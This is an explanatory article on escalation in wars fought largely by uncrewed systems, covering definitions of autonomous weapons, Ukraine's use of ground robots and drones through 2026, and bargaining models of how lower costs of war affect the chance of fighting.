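# Escalation in wars fought mainly by robotic forces

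## What is a war between robotic forces, and what counts as escalation?

A war between robotic forces is an armed conflict in which uncrewed systems do most of the fighting at the front. These systems are aircraft, vehicles and vessels that carry no people but may carry sensors, cargo or weapons. Armies already used them in the Second World War, when German troops steered the Goliath, a small tracked vehicle full of explosives, up to tanks and bunkers by remote control. Such machines now do a larger share of the fighting. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, described a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold.

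No war has yet been fought by machines alone on both sides. The political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019) therefore had no cases to study when he tried to work out the politics of such a war in *Blood and robots*. He reasoned from contrasts, such as the neutron bomb, which kills people and spares buildings, and a *Star Trek* episode in which two planets fight by computer simulation and send their own citizens to die in booths. Anyone who writes about a fully robotic war likewise has to build a model or extrapolate from wars and crises in which people fought alongside the machines.

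### The scale from crewed to autonomous forces

A robotic force is one whose front-line fighting falls mostly to uncrewed systems. Armies become robotic gradually, and most start as a crewed force with some drones. Soldiers hold the ground and crews sit in the tanks and aircraft, while uncrewed systems scout, carry supplies and make some of the strikes. In a remotely operated force, machines go to the front, and the people who steer them and fire their weapons may be in a cellar a few kilometres back or on another continent. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reported in *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) that operators remotely controlled the 28 armed ground robots (uncrewed ground vehicles) that Ukraine sent at Russian positions near Lyman in November 2026. An autonomous force relies on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without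 further human action.

Autonomous and remotely operated forces differ in who picks the target, which has little to do with how sophisticated the machine is. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons on this principle. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive's categories rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. The human is "out of the loop" if the weapon needs no further intervention after activation, and "on the loop" if a person supervises it. So a gun that follows a few hand-written if-then rules can count as autonomous, while a drone with superb image recognition does not if a person chooses what it hits. Software that steers a drone over the last few hundred metres towards a tank its operator has marked does not make the drone autonomous either.

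There is no internationally agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", and the existing ones are still changing, so two people arguing about them may well have different machines in mind. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations' expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, is close to the American wording but adds identifying the target to selecting and engaging it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

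Moving along the scale relocates people more than it removes them:

| People | Crewed force with drones | Remotely operated force | Autonomous force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and crews at the front | Do most of the fighting | Few | Few or none |
| Operators | Support the soldiers | Do the fighting, at a distance | Supervise the weapons, or only activate them |
| Maintainers | Repair and arm equipment behind the front | The same, with more machines to look after | The same, and among the people nearest the fighting |
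| Commanders | Choose missions and targets | Choose missions and targets | Choose where and when to activate weapons, and what the weapons may attack |
| Factory workers | Replace lost equipment | Replace most of what the front loses | Replace most of what the front loses |
| Civilians | Live in the contested area and in the states behind it | The same | The same |

Drones can take many people to operate. The US Air Force needs 210 people, including pilots, sensor operators, intelligence analysts and lawyers, to keep an orbit of four MQ-9 Reaper drones going around the clock, according to *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021). The first commander of the French Reaper squadron used to say that there is "nothing more manned than an unmanned system". The Reaper is a big, expensive aircraft, and a small drone that one soldier flies from a trench needs far less support. But somebody still has to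 build it, charge it and carry it forward, and an enemy who wants to stop the drones can look for those people.

### One-sided and two-sided wars

Each side in a war has its own place on the scale. In what Gartzke calls one-sided "techno-war", one side relies on machines while the other fights with people. His early examples are American drone operations in Pakistan and Yemen. In a two-sided war, both armies send machines. The fight near Lyman was a small example, since Russian drones defeated the Ukrainian robots, as Axe reported in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026). A war can also be two-sided in the air and one-sided on the ground.

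Two decades of one-sided drone campaigns are a poor guide to a war in which both sides use robotic forces. American drones killed militants, while the United States lost at most some aircraft, and the militants had little hope of reaching the operators. Two industrial states, by contrast, can attack each other's operators, factories and cities. The evidence about two-sided war comes from parts of battles. Gartzke expects both kinds of war to push violence back towards people, including civilians.

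### Escalation and thresholds

*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan and colleagues, 2008), a study for the US Air Force by the research organisation RAND, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold, meaning a line that at least one party treats as separating one level of conflict from the next. Fighting can therefore grow heavier for months without anyone regarding it as escalation. Vertical escalation is a rise in intensity, such as Germany's introduction of poison gas on the Western Front. Horizontal escalation widens the area of the conflict or brings in new parties. Iraq attempted this in 1991 by firing missiles at Israel, but Israel stayed out of the war. Morgan and colleagues also describe political escalation, such as adopting more extreme war aims, and acknowledge that many acts fit more than one category.

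Escalation thresholds depend on what each side perceives, and the two sides may not share them. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against one air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation. A war can also escalate gradually, without any single step standing out. The American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping grew from almost nothing until it had wrecked Japan's economy, but no single sinking changed the terms of the war. An army that replaces its infantry with machines one brigade at a time might change a war just as gradually.

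Each government decides for itself whether the loss of a machine crosses a threshold. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet with a crew, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) opens with these incidents. They suggest that losing a crewed aircraft crossed Russia's threshold and losing a drone did not, but two incidents cannot establish that the crew made the difference. The jet was also more valuable than the drone, and it was the second Russian aircraft Turkey had shot down in two months.

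Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder. Herman Kahn's 1965 version had 44 rungs. Lin-Greenberg argues, in a book that MIT News summarised in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that drones add new rungs. Extra rungs give leaders more places to stop, but they also make the first step smaller. Morgan and colleagues object to the ladder image because nobody can fall up a ladder. They prefer the image of a climber on the side of a ravine, who may have to descend some way to make progress and can slip the rest of the way down.

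### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when a state chooses to cross a line it knows is there. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British war economy. Britain fought on, and the United States entered the war sooner than Germany had expected. The remedy for deliberate escalation is deterrence, which means convincing the other side that escalating will leave it worse off.

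In inadvertent escalation, a government acts deliberately but does not realise that the act crosses its opponent's threshold. Deterrence does not prevent this, because the government does not know it is escalating. As United Nations forces drove into North Korea in 1950, Washington considered whether China would intervene and dismissed the possibility. China did intervene, and two more years of attrition followed. Beijing had tried to signal its intention, but did so too subtly and did not realise that the Americans had missed the signal. Historians long put the Chinese threshold at the Yalu river, on China's border. More recent work from Chinese records puts it at the 38th parallel, far to the south. Historians who lacked those records seem to have misplaced the threshold, and a general with only a few intelligence reports can easily make the same mistake.

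Accidental escalation begins with an act that nobody in charge intended. On 24 August 1940 a small group of German bombers hit London because of a navigational error. The Royal Air Force responded by raiding Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. Better equipment, training and orders at the front reduce such accidents but do not eliminate them.

An autonomous weapon could be involved in any of these. If it misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier and attacks it, the escalation is accidental. If it destroys the radar its commanders wanted destroyed, but the enemy reads the strike as preparation for a nuclear attack, the escalation is inadvertent.

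Analysts disagree about how worrying the unintended kinds of escalation are. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, know of no accidental war, but they do find unintended escalation, both in crises and in wars already under way. These observations are compatible because onset, the first use of force in a dispute, nearly always requires someone's decision, whereas mistakes have far more opportunities to occur during a war, when there is also far less time to explain them.

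### Conquest, coercion and resolve

A state can use force to get what it wants through conquest or coercion. Conquest means taking it, while coercion means making the opponent hand it over by hurting them or threatening to. Gartzke illustrates the difference with a mugging. A mugger who demands money is using coercion, because the victim still decides whether to pay, whereas one who knocks the victim out and goes through his pockets is using conquest. An army can conquer a province, but it can change an opponent's policy only through coercion. Conquest depends on capability, while coercion depends heavily on resolve, meaning how much a side will endure to get its way.

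The same bloodshed can serve either purpose. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a 1966 chapter that writers on coercion still start from, Schelling gives the example of Verdun, where the Germans may have wanted either to remove French infantry as a military obstacle or to make the loss of sons and husbands so painful that France would welcome surrender. If machines replaced the French infantry, the first aim would still make sense, but the second would be much harder to achieve. Schelling noted the difficulty in passing when he wrote, about drivers who bully their way through a junction, that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle." The vehicle's owner may still mind paying for the damage, and has other things to lose. Gartzke's theory of robotic war builds on this point.

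### Four questions in place of one

Asking whether robotic forces make war "more dangerous" combines questions about how often fighting starts, how far it escalates, how long it lasts, and who dies. War could become more dangerous in one of these respects and less so in another. Lin-Greenberg complained in 2022 that research on technology and war had concentrated on onset and neglected what happens after forces deploy. In a later book, he argues that drones make conflicts more frequent but less escalatory. Alnajar, reviewing the book, objects that he never says whether this means more or less violence overall. Gartzke predicts wars that are more frequent and less decisive, with weaker inhibitions against attacking civilians.

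Uncrewed systems could make each clash less likely to grow into a large war but still raise the expected death toll by making clashes more frequent. Suppose two rivals have ten armed clashes in a decade, and each has a 2 per cent chance of growing into a war that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll from such wars is 10 × 0.02 × 100,000, or 20,000 deaths. If uncrewed systems halve the chance that a clash grows but triple the number of clashes, the expected toll rises to 30 × 0.01 × 100,000, or 30,000. If the size of the large war stays the same, a k-fold increase in clashes raises the expected toll unless the chance of growth falls by at least the same factor. An experiment that measures only how leaders respond to one incident cannot show whether uncrewed systems raise the expected toll, because it leaves out the number of incidents.

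The length of a war complicates the calculation, because with each additional month there is more time in which someone may cross a threshold. Total deaths also don't distinguish soldiers from civilians. A war that killed fewer people overall, but killed them in factories and apartment blocks instead of trenches, would be less dangerous for soldiers and more dangerous for civilians.

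## How far has Ukraine's front line been handed to machines?

By late 2026, machines did much of the transport along Ukraine's front line, but small groups of infantry still held nearly all the positions. Ground robots brought up ammunition and evacuated the wounded, while aerial drones carried out surveillance and strikes. The Ukrainian army was somewhere between a crewed force with drones and a remotely operated one, though some brigades had moved much further toward remote operation than others.

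### Supply and evacuation

Ukraine created a separate branch for drones of every kind, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in June 2024, and its government paid for a first batch of ground robots that November. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, counts 117 military units using ground robots in January 2026 and 230 in May, and more than 200 Ukrainian manufacturers supplying the robots. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, puts the fleet at several thousand machines, most of which look like flatbed trolleys on caterpillar tracks.

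The Defence Ministry recorded 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). November set another record with 31,769, which brought the total since January to 203,019, according to УНН's *Более 200 тысяч миссий за 11 месяцев* (2026). The November figure averages one completed mission about every 82 seconds.

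These figures come from the ministry's e-points system. A unit logs each successful mission in Delta, the army's battle-management software, and earns points that it can spend on equipment. The total therefore leaves out failed missions, and units have a reason to log as many as they can. The system checks completed missions, which should limit over-reporting, but the ministry still produces the count itself.

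One Ukrainian battalion said robots sent to fetch wounded soldiers failed to reach them in four cases out of five, according to The Week's *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield*. The 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of ground robots, says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. Both reports could be true, because terrain, distance and jamming differ from one sector to the next, and the brigade is describing completed evacuations rather than attempts.

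Very few of these missions involve shooting. Bidochko found that about 95 per cent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2 per cent are combat. The robots' monthly deliveries rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. If the whole army had the same 2 per cent share, November's total would include about 640 combat missions, or 21 a day along the whole front. That is a rough guess, because this brigade has more robots and practice than most.

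Russia also has a programme, but it is smaller. Bidochko cites at least 32 documented Russian models, of which at least 20 are confirmed as used in combat.

### Why a thinly manned front still kills people

Livingstone reported in February 2026 that in some sectors no more than 12 Ukrainian fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front, or about one soldier every 400 to 800 metres.

CSIS estimated that by the end of 2025 Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties, counting killed, wounded and missing, and Ukraine 500,000 to 600,000. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in February 2026 that Russia was losing 156 soldiers per square kilometre in the Donetsk region. He wants to raise that above 200, the level at which he thinks Russia could no longer advance. His figure is Ukraine's count of its enemy's losses, and it does not separate losses to drones from losses to shells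 and mines.

Roman Kostenko, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, estimated in early 2025 that drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides. This is a politician's estimate, and any such share depends on how casualties are attributed. A drone may find the target that a howitzer then hits, or kill a soldier whom a mine has already badly wounded. A count based on video will also overstate the drones' share, because drones film their own strikes and shells do not.

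Drones kill so many people on a nearly empty front because they make movement dangerous a long way behind it. Soldiers call this area the kill zone. Reconnaissance drones watch it constantly, and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target using an onboard camera, can strike within minutes. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), an army can hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front line. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reports that in some sectors getting to a position can now be more dangerous than holding it.

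Spreading soldiers out makes them harder to hit but also harder to supply. Bidochko describes a load moving from a large truck to a pickup, then to a motorcycle or all-terrain vehicle, and finally onto somebody's back. Each transfer makes the load smaller and gives Russian reconnaissance another pattern to notice. Scattered positions also need more batteries, jammers and building material than a crowded trench did. Some soldiers have had to walk 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions.

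In a made-up example, four soldiers hold a position, four others relieve them once a month, and two carriers walk in with supplies every third day and walk out again. The soldiers make 8 crossings of the kill zone each month and the carriers make 40. If each crossing has a 1 per cent chance of ending in death or injury, crossings alone cause an average of 0.48 casualties a month. If robots take over the supply runs, the average falls to 0.08, even though four soldiers still hold the position.

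Trench Art's *One of Ukraine's First Ground Combat Robots Was a Radio-Controlled Toy Car* suggests that most Ukrainian casualties may now occur in the miles behind the front rather than at it, but this is conjecture, because no published count shows where in the kill zone people die. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, gives the idea some support with its finding that Russian drones are partly achieving "battlefield air interdiction" of Ukrainian supply routes, which means cutting off the front by attacking what moves towards it.

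Each army can attack the other's ground robots. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that the losses are forcing Russia to put troops and armour back into supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally for the whole war since 2022 stood at only 3,213 on 23 November. The two numbers may count different things, since a hit does not always destroy a robot and two pilots can report the same hit. Even if the number is wrong, the claimed effect on supply runs is plausible, because soldiers at the front still need food and people have to deliver it when there are no robots.

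### What a robot costs and what it saves

A supply robot's value comes from the trips that people no longer have to make. If, in the same example, each robot costs $15,000 and one is lost in every five round trips, the army loses two robots, worth $30,000, over ten trips a month. Those trips prevent 0.4 casualties, at a cost of $75,000 per casualty avoided. If Russian drones become twice as dangerous to everything that moves, the army loses twice as many robots but also avoids twice as many casualties, so the cost per casualty avoided stays the same.

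Ukrainian commanders accept exchange rates in this range. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed six robots on the way to him, and the seventh made a 64-kilometre trip and brought him back alive. At the assumed price, the rescue cost $90,000 in lost machines. The equipment losses were heavy, but the alternative was to send stretcher teams over the same ground.

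Maksym Vasylchenko, who runs the robot maker Tencore, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day. That is 60 to 150 a month, or roughly $0.9 million to $2.3 million at $15,000 each. Vasylchenko benefits from heavy losses because he sells the replacements, and other brigades may not lose as many. Ukraine has largely chosen to build light machines and replace them, because armour adds weight, heat and cost. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, expects larger production runs in 2026 to lower the unit price.

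It is much less certain how many soldiers all this saves. In 2024 the Ukrainian General Staff used a model to estimate that systematic use of ground robots could cut personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30 per cent. This forecast assumes Ukraine's circumstances: a front that hardly moves, the same supply routes day after day, and a shortage of men. An army fighting far from home would have to bring its spare parts, repair teams and communications with it.

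### Robots in the assault

Ukraine carried out its first documented all-robot assault near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, in December 2024. In *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (2026), the retired Australian general Mick Ryan describes dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that scouted, cleared mines and fired machine guns, all controlled by human operators. In the summer of 2025, a few small uncrewed wagons, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives, drove at a Russian trench. One exploded, and the others stayed back to observe. According to the Deccan Herald, a cardboard sign offering to surrender then appeared above the trench, and two Russian soldiers walked over to the Ukrainian lines.

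The assault near Lyman, reported on 6 November 2026, was far larger. Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent 28 armed ground robots, and no infantry, at the Russian 144th Motor Rifle Division near the Chornyi Zherebets river. According to 24 Канал, the robots carried three kinds of weapon. Eighteen had two AT4 anti-tank launchers each, for use against light fortifications and vehicles. Two had Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers to suppress the defenders, which can fire up to 390 grenades a minute as far as 2,200 metres. The other eight carried only explosives and were meant to reach the trenches and detonate.

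An AT4 fires once, so the 18 launcher robots had 36 shots in total and no crew to reload. They never broke into the defenders' positions. According to the Russian accounts, the defenders stopped them with massed FPV drones and munitions dropped from the air. Much of the fight was therefore between Ukrainian machines on the ground and Russian machines in the air, with people steering both remotely.

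Nearly all public information about the fight comes from the Russian side, which won it. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* attributes the number of robots, the weapons and the result to Russian Telegram channels. There is also video, which the Israeli military commentator Yigal Levin first pointed out. Neither Defense Express nor 24 Канал says how many of the 28 robots Russia destroyed or whether any Russian soldier died. 24 Канал calls it the first assault in history by robots alone, but the robot-only assault at Lyptsi took place almost two years earlier.

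A much smaller action in 2026 went better. Five Russian soldiers had slipped behind Ukrainian lines north of Dobropillya and hidden in a few small buildings. They thought nobody had noticed them, and expected nearby troops to open fire if anyone had. According to Noone, Ukrainian operators attacked with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying heavy machine guns, and killed all five without using infantry. The Russians were isolated and surprised, and no Russian drones appear in the account.

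The difference in the air probably mattered more than the number of robots. Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive near Lyman in September and October 2026, also suggests this. The Third Army Corps, which later sent the 28 robots, retook more than 176 square kilometres. Its armoured vehicles reached heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack, which analysts at the Institute for the Study of War took as a sign that Ukraine had the advantage in drones (Zoria, 2026, *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight*). Heavy drones also set down some attack robots more than 10 kilometres behind the Russian lines (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive*).

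Axe gives the November defeat little weight because Ukrainian factories are building tens of thousands of ground robots and a later attempt could succeed. Mass production makes the lost robots easier to replace, but a second wave would face the same drones overhead unless someone countered them first.

### What still needs people

The robots in Vivaldi cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers had to ride in and hold the ground, as Axe (2026) points out in *Armored assaults aren't dead*. Ryan takes his motto from The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026), in which infantry still wins the war but "the robots go to the enemy first." The most ambitious claim is that machines in effect replaced about 6,000 infantrymen during the operation. 24 Канал reports this figure without showing how it was calculated. It also quotes a robot-unit commander,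 Mykola Zinkevych, as saying that robots handled up to 80 per cent of supply and 90 per cent of evacuation. If the figure of 6,000 is roughly right, most of those men would have been doing supply and evacuation work.

Noone reports that Ukraine used robots more to hold and retake positions in the six months to September 2026. A robot with a machine gun can stop people crossing a field, but it is harder for a robot to search a cellar or climb out of a crater. RAND points out that infantry can climb, jump and wade through places where wheels and tracks get stuck, and few strongpoints can be reached by paved road. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat put an armed robot ashore on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where Ukrainian commandos had landed two years before. The robot engaged targets, but the outcome of the raid remains unclear.

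Robots also take up a lot of operator time. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally needs another operator, and missions are long. On one evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot travelled about 12 kilometres each way in 12 hours, an average of 2 kilometres an hour, which is slower than walking pace. An FPV drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact, but the wounded soldier survived. Evacuating one casualty can therefore occupy an operator for half a day. He is much less exposed than a stretcher team, though the risk to him depends on how close to the fighting he has to sit.

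Distance makes the radio link the weak point. Builders designed many early robots for a control range of 2 to 5 kilometres, and supply routes through the kill zone now run to 15 or 20. Ukrainian units switch between several kinds of link, and each has its own way of failing:

| Link | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Simple | Jamming, hills and vegetation interrupt it |
| Fibre-optic cable | No one can jam it | It limits the robot's range, and blasts or rough ground can cut it |
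| Starlink satellite internet | Works at long range | Russia has been jamming it since mid-2026, and it often has too little capacity for continuous combat video |

Ukraine has had an advantage here since February 2026, when Starlink blocked the Russian military's use of its terminals. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone that the advantage may not last. Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block the service, and Bidochko warns that Rassvet, a new Russian satellite network, could narrow the gap by giving Russia a service of its own.

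Mechanics also have to repair the machines close to the front and adapt them to the local terrain. A vehicle that works in a ruined town may fail in dense woodland, and crews often discover this in combat because the test range was easier to cross.

### How much of this is autonomous?

Very little of Ukraine's front line has been handed to machines, if that means letting them choose what to attack. The head of the manufacturer Ark Robotics estimates that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. His figure is a guess rather than a survey result, but it goes against his commercial interest in making the technology sound advanced. RAND also finds that ground robots are mostly operated remotely, with some tasks automated, such as highlighting enemy positions.

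News reports use "autonomous" more loosely. 24 Канал says that the robots dropped behind Russian lines moved "autonomously" towards their assigned targets. That describes how they drove and leaves open who decided to fire. DevDroid sells a system that uses several cameras and AI to detect people and movement at longer range, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The system helps the operator find a target, which does not alone make the robot an autonomous weapon.

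Aerial drones are further ahead in autonomy than ground robots. Noone writes that both sides increasingly use fully autonomous ones, which is hard to reconcile with the 1 per cent figure unless he includes drones that fly the last stretch on their own to a target a pilot has already picked. Flying is also easier to automate. A drone passes over the shell holes that a ground robot has to detect, assess and drive around, and even the latest machine-vision systems perform poorly on churned-up ground. The computers needed for this must either be on the robot, which makes it more expensive to lose, or be elsewhere and depend on the same vulnerable link.

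Jamming is the strongest reason to expect robots to become more autonomous. A robot that loses its signal in the open is stuck there until a drone finds it, so Ukrainian developers are working first on navigation without GPS and on robots that can continue or turn back on their own when the link fails. Tollast expects them to "crack the problem at scale." Being able to drive itself home does not make a supply robot any more of a weapon. But when an armed robot loses its link, it also loses contact with the person who decides when to fire, so its designers must choose whether it holds fire or picks its own targets.

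## Does removing soldiers make a state more likely to start a fight?

Ukraine turned to robots during a war that Russia had started. A government that already has a robotic force when a dispute begins must still decide whether to fight. Many writers expect such governments to fight more often, because the prospect of losing their own soldiers is one of the things that holds governments back.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes an offensive war less politically risky, because fewer of the attacker's soldiers die. A strong state that attacks a weak one then faces less anger at home. Between equally strong states, they expect more small clashes, any of which could grow. Even assuming that the weapons comply with basic military ethics and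 harm no more civilians than conventional forces do, they think the problem gets worse as the machines improve, since better machines can replace more soldiers. They propose requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield, so that the danger to its own soldiers makes a government hesitate to attack.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* makes a legal version of the argument. Under the War Powers Resolution, an American president must notify Congress within 48 hours of deploying forces, and must withdraw them after 60 days if Congress refuses a longer stay. The law seems to assume that a deployment involves people. A president who sent only machines might decide that it did not apply, and that decision might be popular. The argument is a forecast of how government lawyers would read the law, which Congress could rewrite.

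Both arguments are about what one government would lose in a war, and they leave out how its rival might respond. If one state expects to lose less by fighting, its rival may notice and offer it a better deal to avoid being attacked. Lower expected losses should change the terms of a settlement, but it is less obvious that they make one harder to reach.

### The bargaining range

Political scientists usually approach this question with the model in Fearon (1995), *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fearon asks why states fight at all, since fighting harms both sides and both would be better off agreeing on the likely result without it. In his example, two players have to divide $100. They can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. If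 machines cut the cost of war to $5 a side, war is worth $45 to each, and both still prefer some splits to war, but only those that give each player between $45 and $55.

More generally, suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would reduce A's payoff by a and B's by b. War is worth p − a to A, so A prefers any larger share to war. War is worth 1 − p − b to B, so B will let A have any share up to p + b. The bargaining range runs from p − a to p + b, and its width is a + b.

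Costs in this model are fractions of the prize. If a is 0.2, A would give up a fifth of the prize to avoid fighting. The costs include lost equipment, money, deaths and trouble at home, and robots reduce only some of these.

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, reason that nuclear weapons should make war less likely and that drones may do the opposite. Nuclear weapons increase the losses from war, which widens the range of settlements both sides prefer to fighting, while drones may narrow it. But a narrow range does not by itself cause a war. If A knows both its chance of winning (p) and B's losses from war (b), it can demand exactly p + b, and B gains nothing by refusing, however small those losses are.

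Bargaining fails in this way only if B knows something that A does not and cannot convince A just by saying so. Fearon argues that a state that dreads war has a strong incentive to claim that it doesn't, so A learns nothing from the claim.

In the simplest version of the model, A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand, and B either accepts it or fights. The effect of reducing the losses from war then depends on what A does not know. The numbers in the next two examples are made up, since nobody has measured these losses for a real dispute.

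### If A does not know what fighting would cost B

Suppose B's cost of fighting is equally likely to be any value from 0 to C. A demands a share of p + d, which is d more than it would win on average in a war, before costs. B fights if its cost is below d, which has probability d/C.

To find the best demand, consider what happens if A asks for slightly more. It gains the extra amount if B gives in, which has a probability of 1 − d/C. But a B whose cost is almost exactly d, and who would have given in, now fights. Against that opponent A ends up with p − a instead of p + d, a loss of d + a. The chance of meeting such an opponent is 1/C for each unit by which A raises its demand. A should stop where the gain equals the loss:

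1 − d/C = (d + a)/C, so d = (C − a)/2

Dividing d by C gives the chance of war:

chance of war = 1/2 − a/(2C)

This holds as long as a is smaller than C and the demand does not exceed the whole prize. If a is at least C, A does best to demand only p, and B accepts. Fearon proved that, for many distributions besides this one, the risk of war is above zero whenever A's own cost is small enough.

With a = 0.2 and C = 0.4, the chance of war is 25 per cent. Suppose A replaces its soldiers with machines and its cost of fighting falls to 0.05, while B's costs stay the same. A now has less to lose if B refuses, so it raises its demand from p + 0.1 to p + 0.175, and the chance of war rises to 44 per cent. B still chooses whether to fight, so anyone who looked only at who fired first would blame B, even though A's switch to machines raised the chance of war.

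If both sides' losses from war fall to a quarter of their earlier level, the chance of war returns to 25 per cent. A has less to lose, but B is also readier to fight, and A takes that into account. If only B's possible losses fall to a quarter, A demands no more than p and there is no war. So a robotic force can make peace more likely when it belongs to the state that receives the demand, at least if the other state knows how little that state would now lose by fighting.

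### If A does not know how strong B is

Now suppose A knows both sides' costs but is unsure who would win. B knows p, while A knows only that it lies in a band of width w, with every value equally likely.

If A demands a share x, B fights when p is below x − b, because its own prospects are then good enough to make fighting worthwhile. By asking for slightly more, A again gains the extra amount if B gives in, and again turns one borderline opponent from giving in to fighting. With that opponent A could have had p + b and gets p − a, so it loses a + b. The chance of meeting that opponent is 1/w for each unit by which A raises its demand. Gain and loss are equal when the chance that B gives in is (a + b)/w, so:

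chance of war = 1 − (a + b)/w

The formula holds when a + b is smaller than w. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.7, so w = 0.4. If the two sides' losses in money and lives (a + b) total 0.3, the chance of war is 25 per cent. If they fall to 0.075, it is 81 per cent. A given reduction in losses has the same effect whichever side it comes from.

| What A does not know | Whose costs fall to a quarter | Costs | Chance of war |
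|---|---|---|---|
| B's cost | Nobody's | a = 0.2, C = 0.4 | 25% |
| B's cost | A's | a = 0.05, C = 0.4 | 44% |
| B's cost | B's | a = 0.2, C = 0.1 | 0% |
| B's cost | Both | a = 0.05, C = 0.1 | 25% |
| A's chance of winning (w = 0.4) | Nobody's | a + b = 0.3 | 25% |
| A's chance of winning (w = 0.4) | Both | a + b = 0.075 | 81% |

When both sides' costs fall, the chance of war stays the same in the example where A is unsure about B's cost, but more than triples in the one where A is unsure who would win. In the first example, A's uncertainty shrinks along with the costs, because there is less cost to be unsure about. In the second, A remains just as unsure who would win, and the lower costs make it more willing to risk war.

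Fearon's example of hidden strength is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russia's forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. The tsar's government refused to compromise because it did not believe Japan would dare attack.

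Robotic forces may be even harder to judge from outside, though this is an extrapolation. A satellite can count tanks, but it cannot show how well a drone's software copes with jamming. But drones are also good at spying. According to New Books Network's *Erik Lin-Greenberg, "The Remote Revolution"*, a summary of his book, Lin-Greenberg argues that the intelligence drones collect can help states avoid high-stakes conflicts. In the model, better intelligence narrows w. If costs fell to a quarter of their original level, w would also have to fall to a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.1, to cancel the effect.

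The average loss from war can fall even as war becomes more likely. In the example about who would win, the average loss is the chance of war multiplied by its cost. It falls from 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075, to 0.81 × 0.075, or about 0.061. But if machines had cut the combined costs only from 0.3 to 0.2, the average loss would have been 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, a third more than at the start. A small reduction in costs could therefore lead to a higher average loss than a large one. These figures include only the costs that the two governments take into account, so they leave out damage to bystanders' property unless somebody in power cares about it.

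Fearon also describes how war can start even when neither state hides anything from the other. A state that expects its rival to grow stronger may attack now, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. That attack is more tempting if fewer of the state's soldiers would die in it. A country with a two-year lead in robots might reason this way, and its rival could not prevent the attack by offering better terms if neither side believed the deal would last.

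### Do voters object less?

The model assumes that a falls, and it treats each state as a single actor. Fearon deliberately leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the burden. Removing soldiers changes such a leader's decision only if soldiers' deaths would have caused the leader trouble. Such trouble is more likely in a democracy. Russia's government has kept fighting in Ukraine despite its enormous losses.

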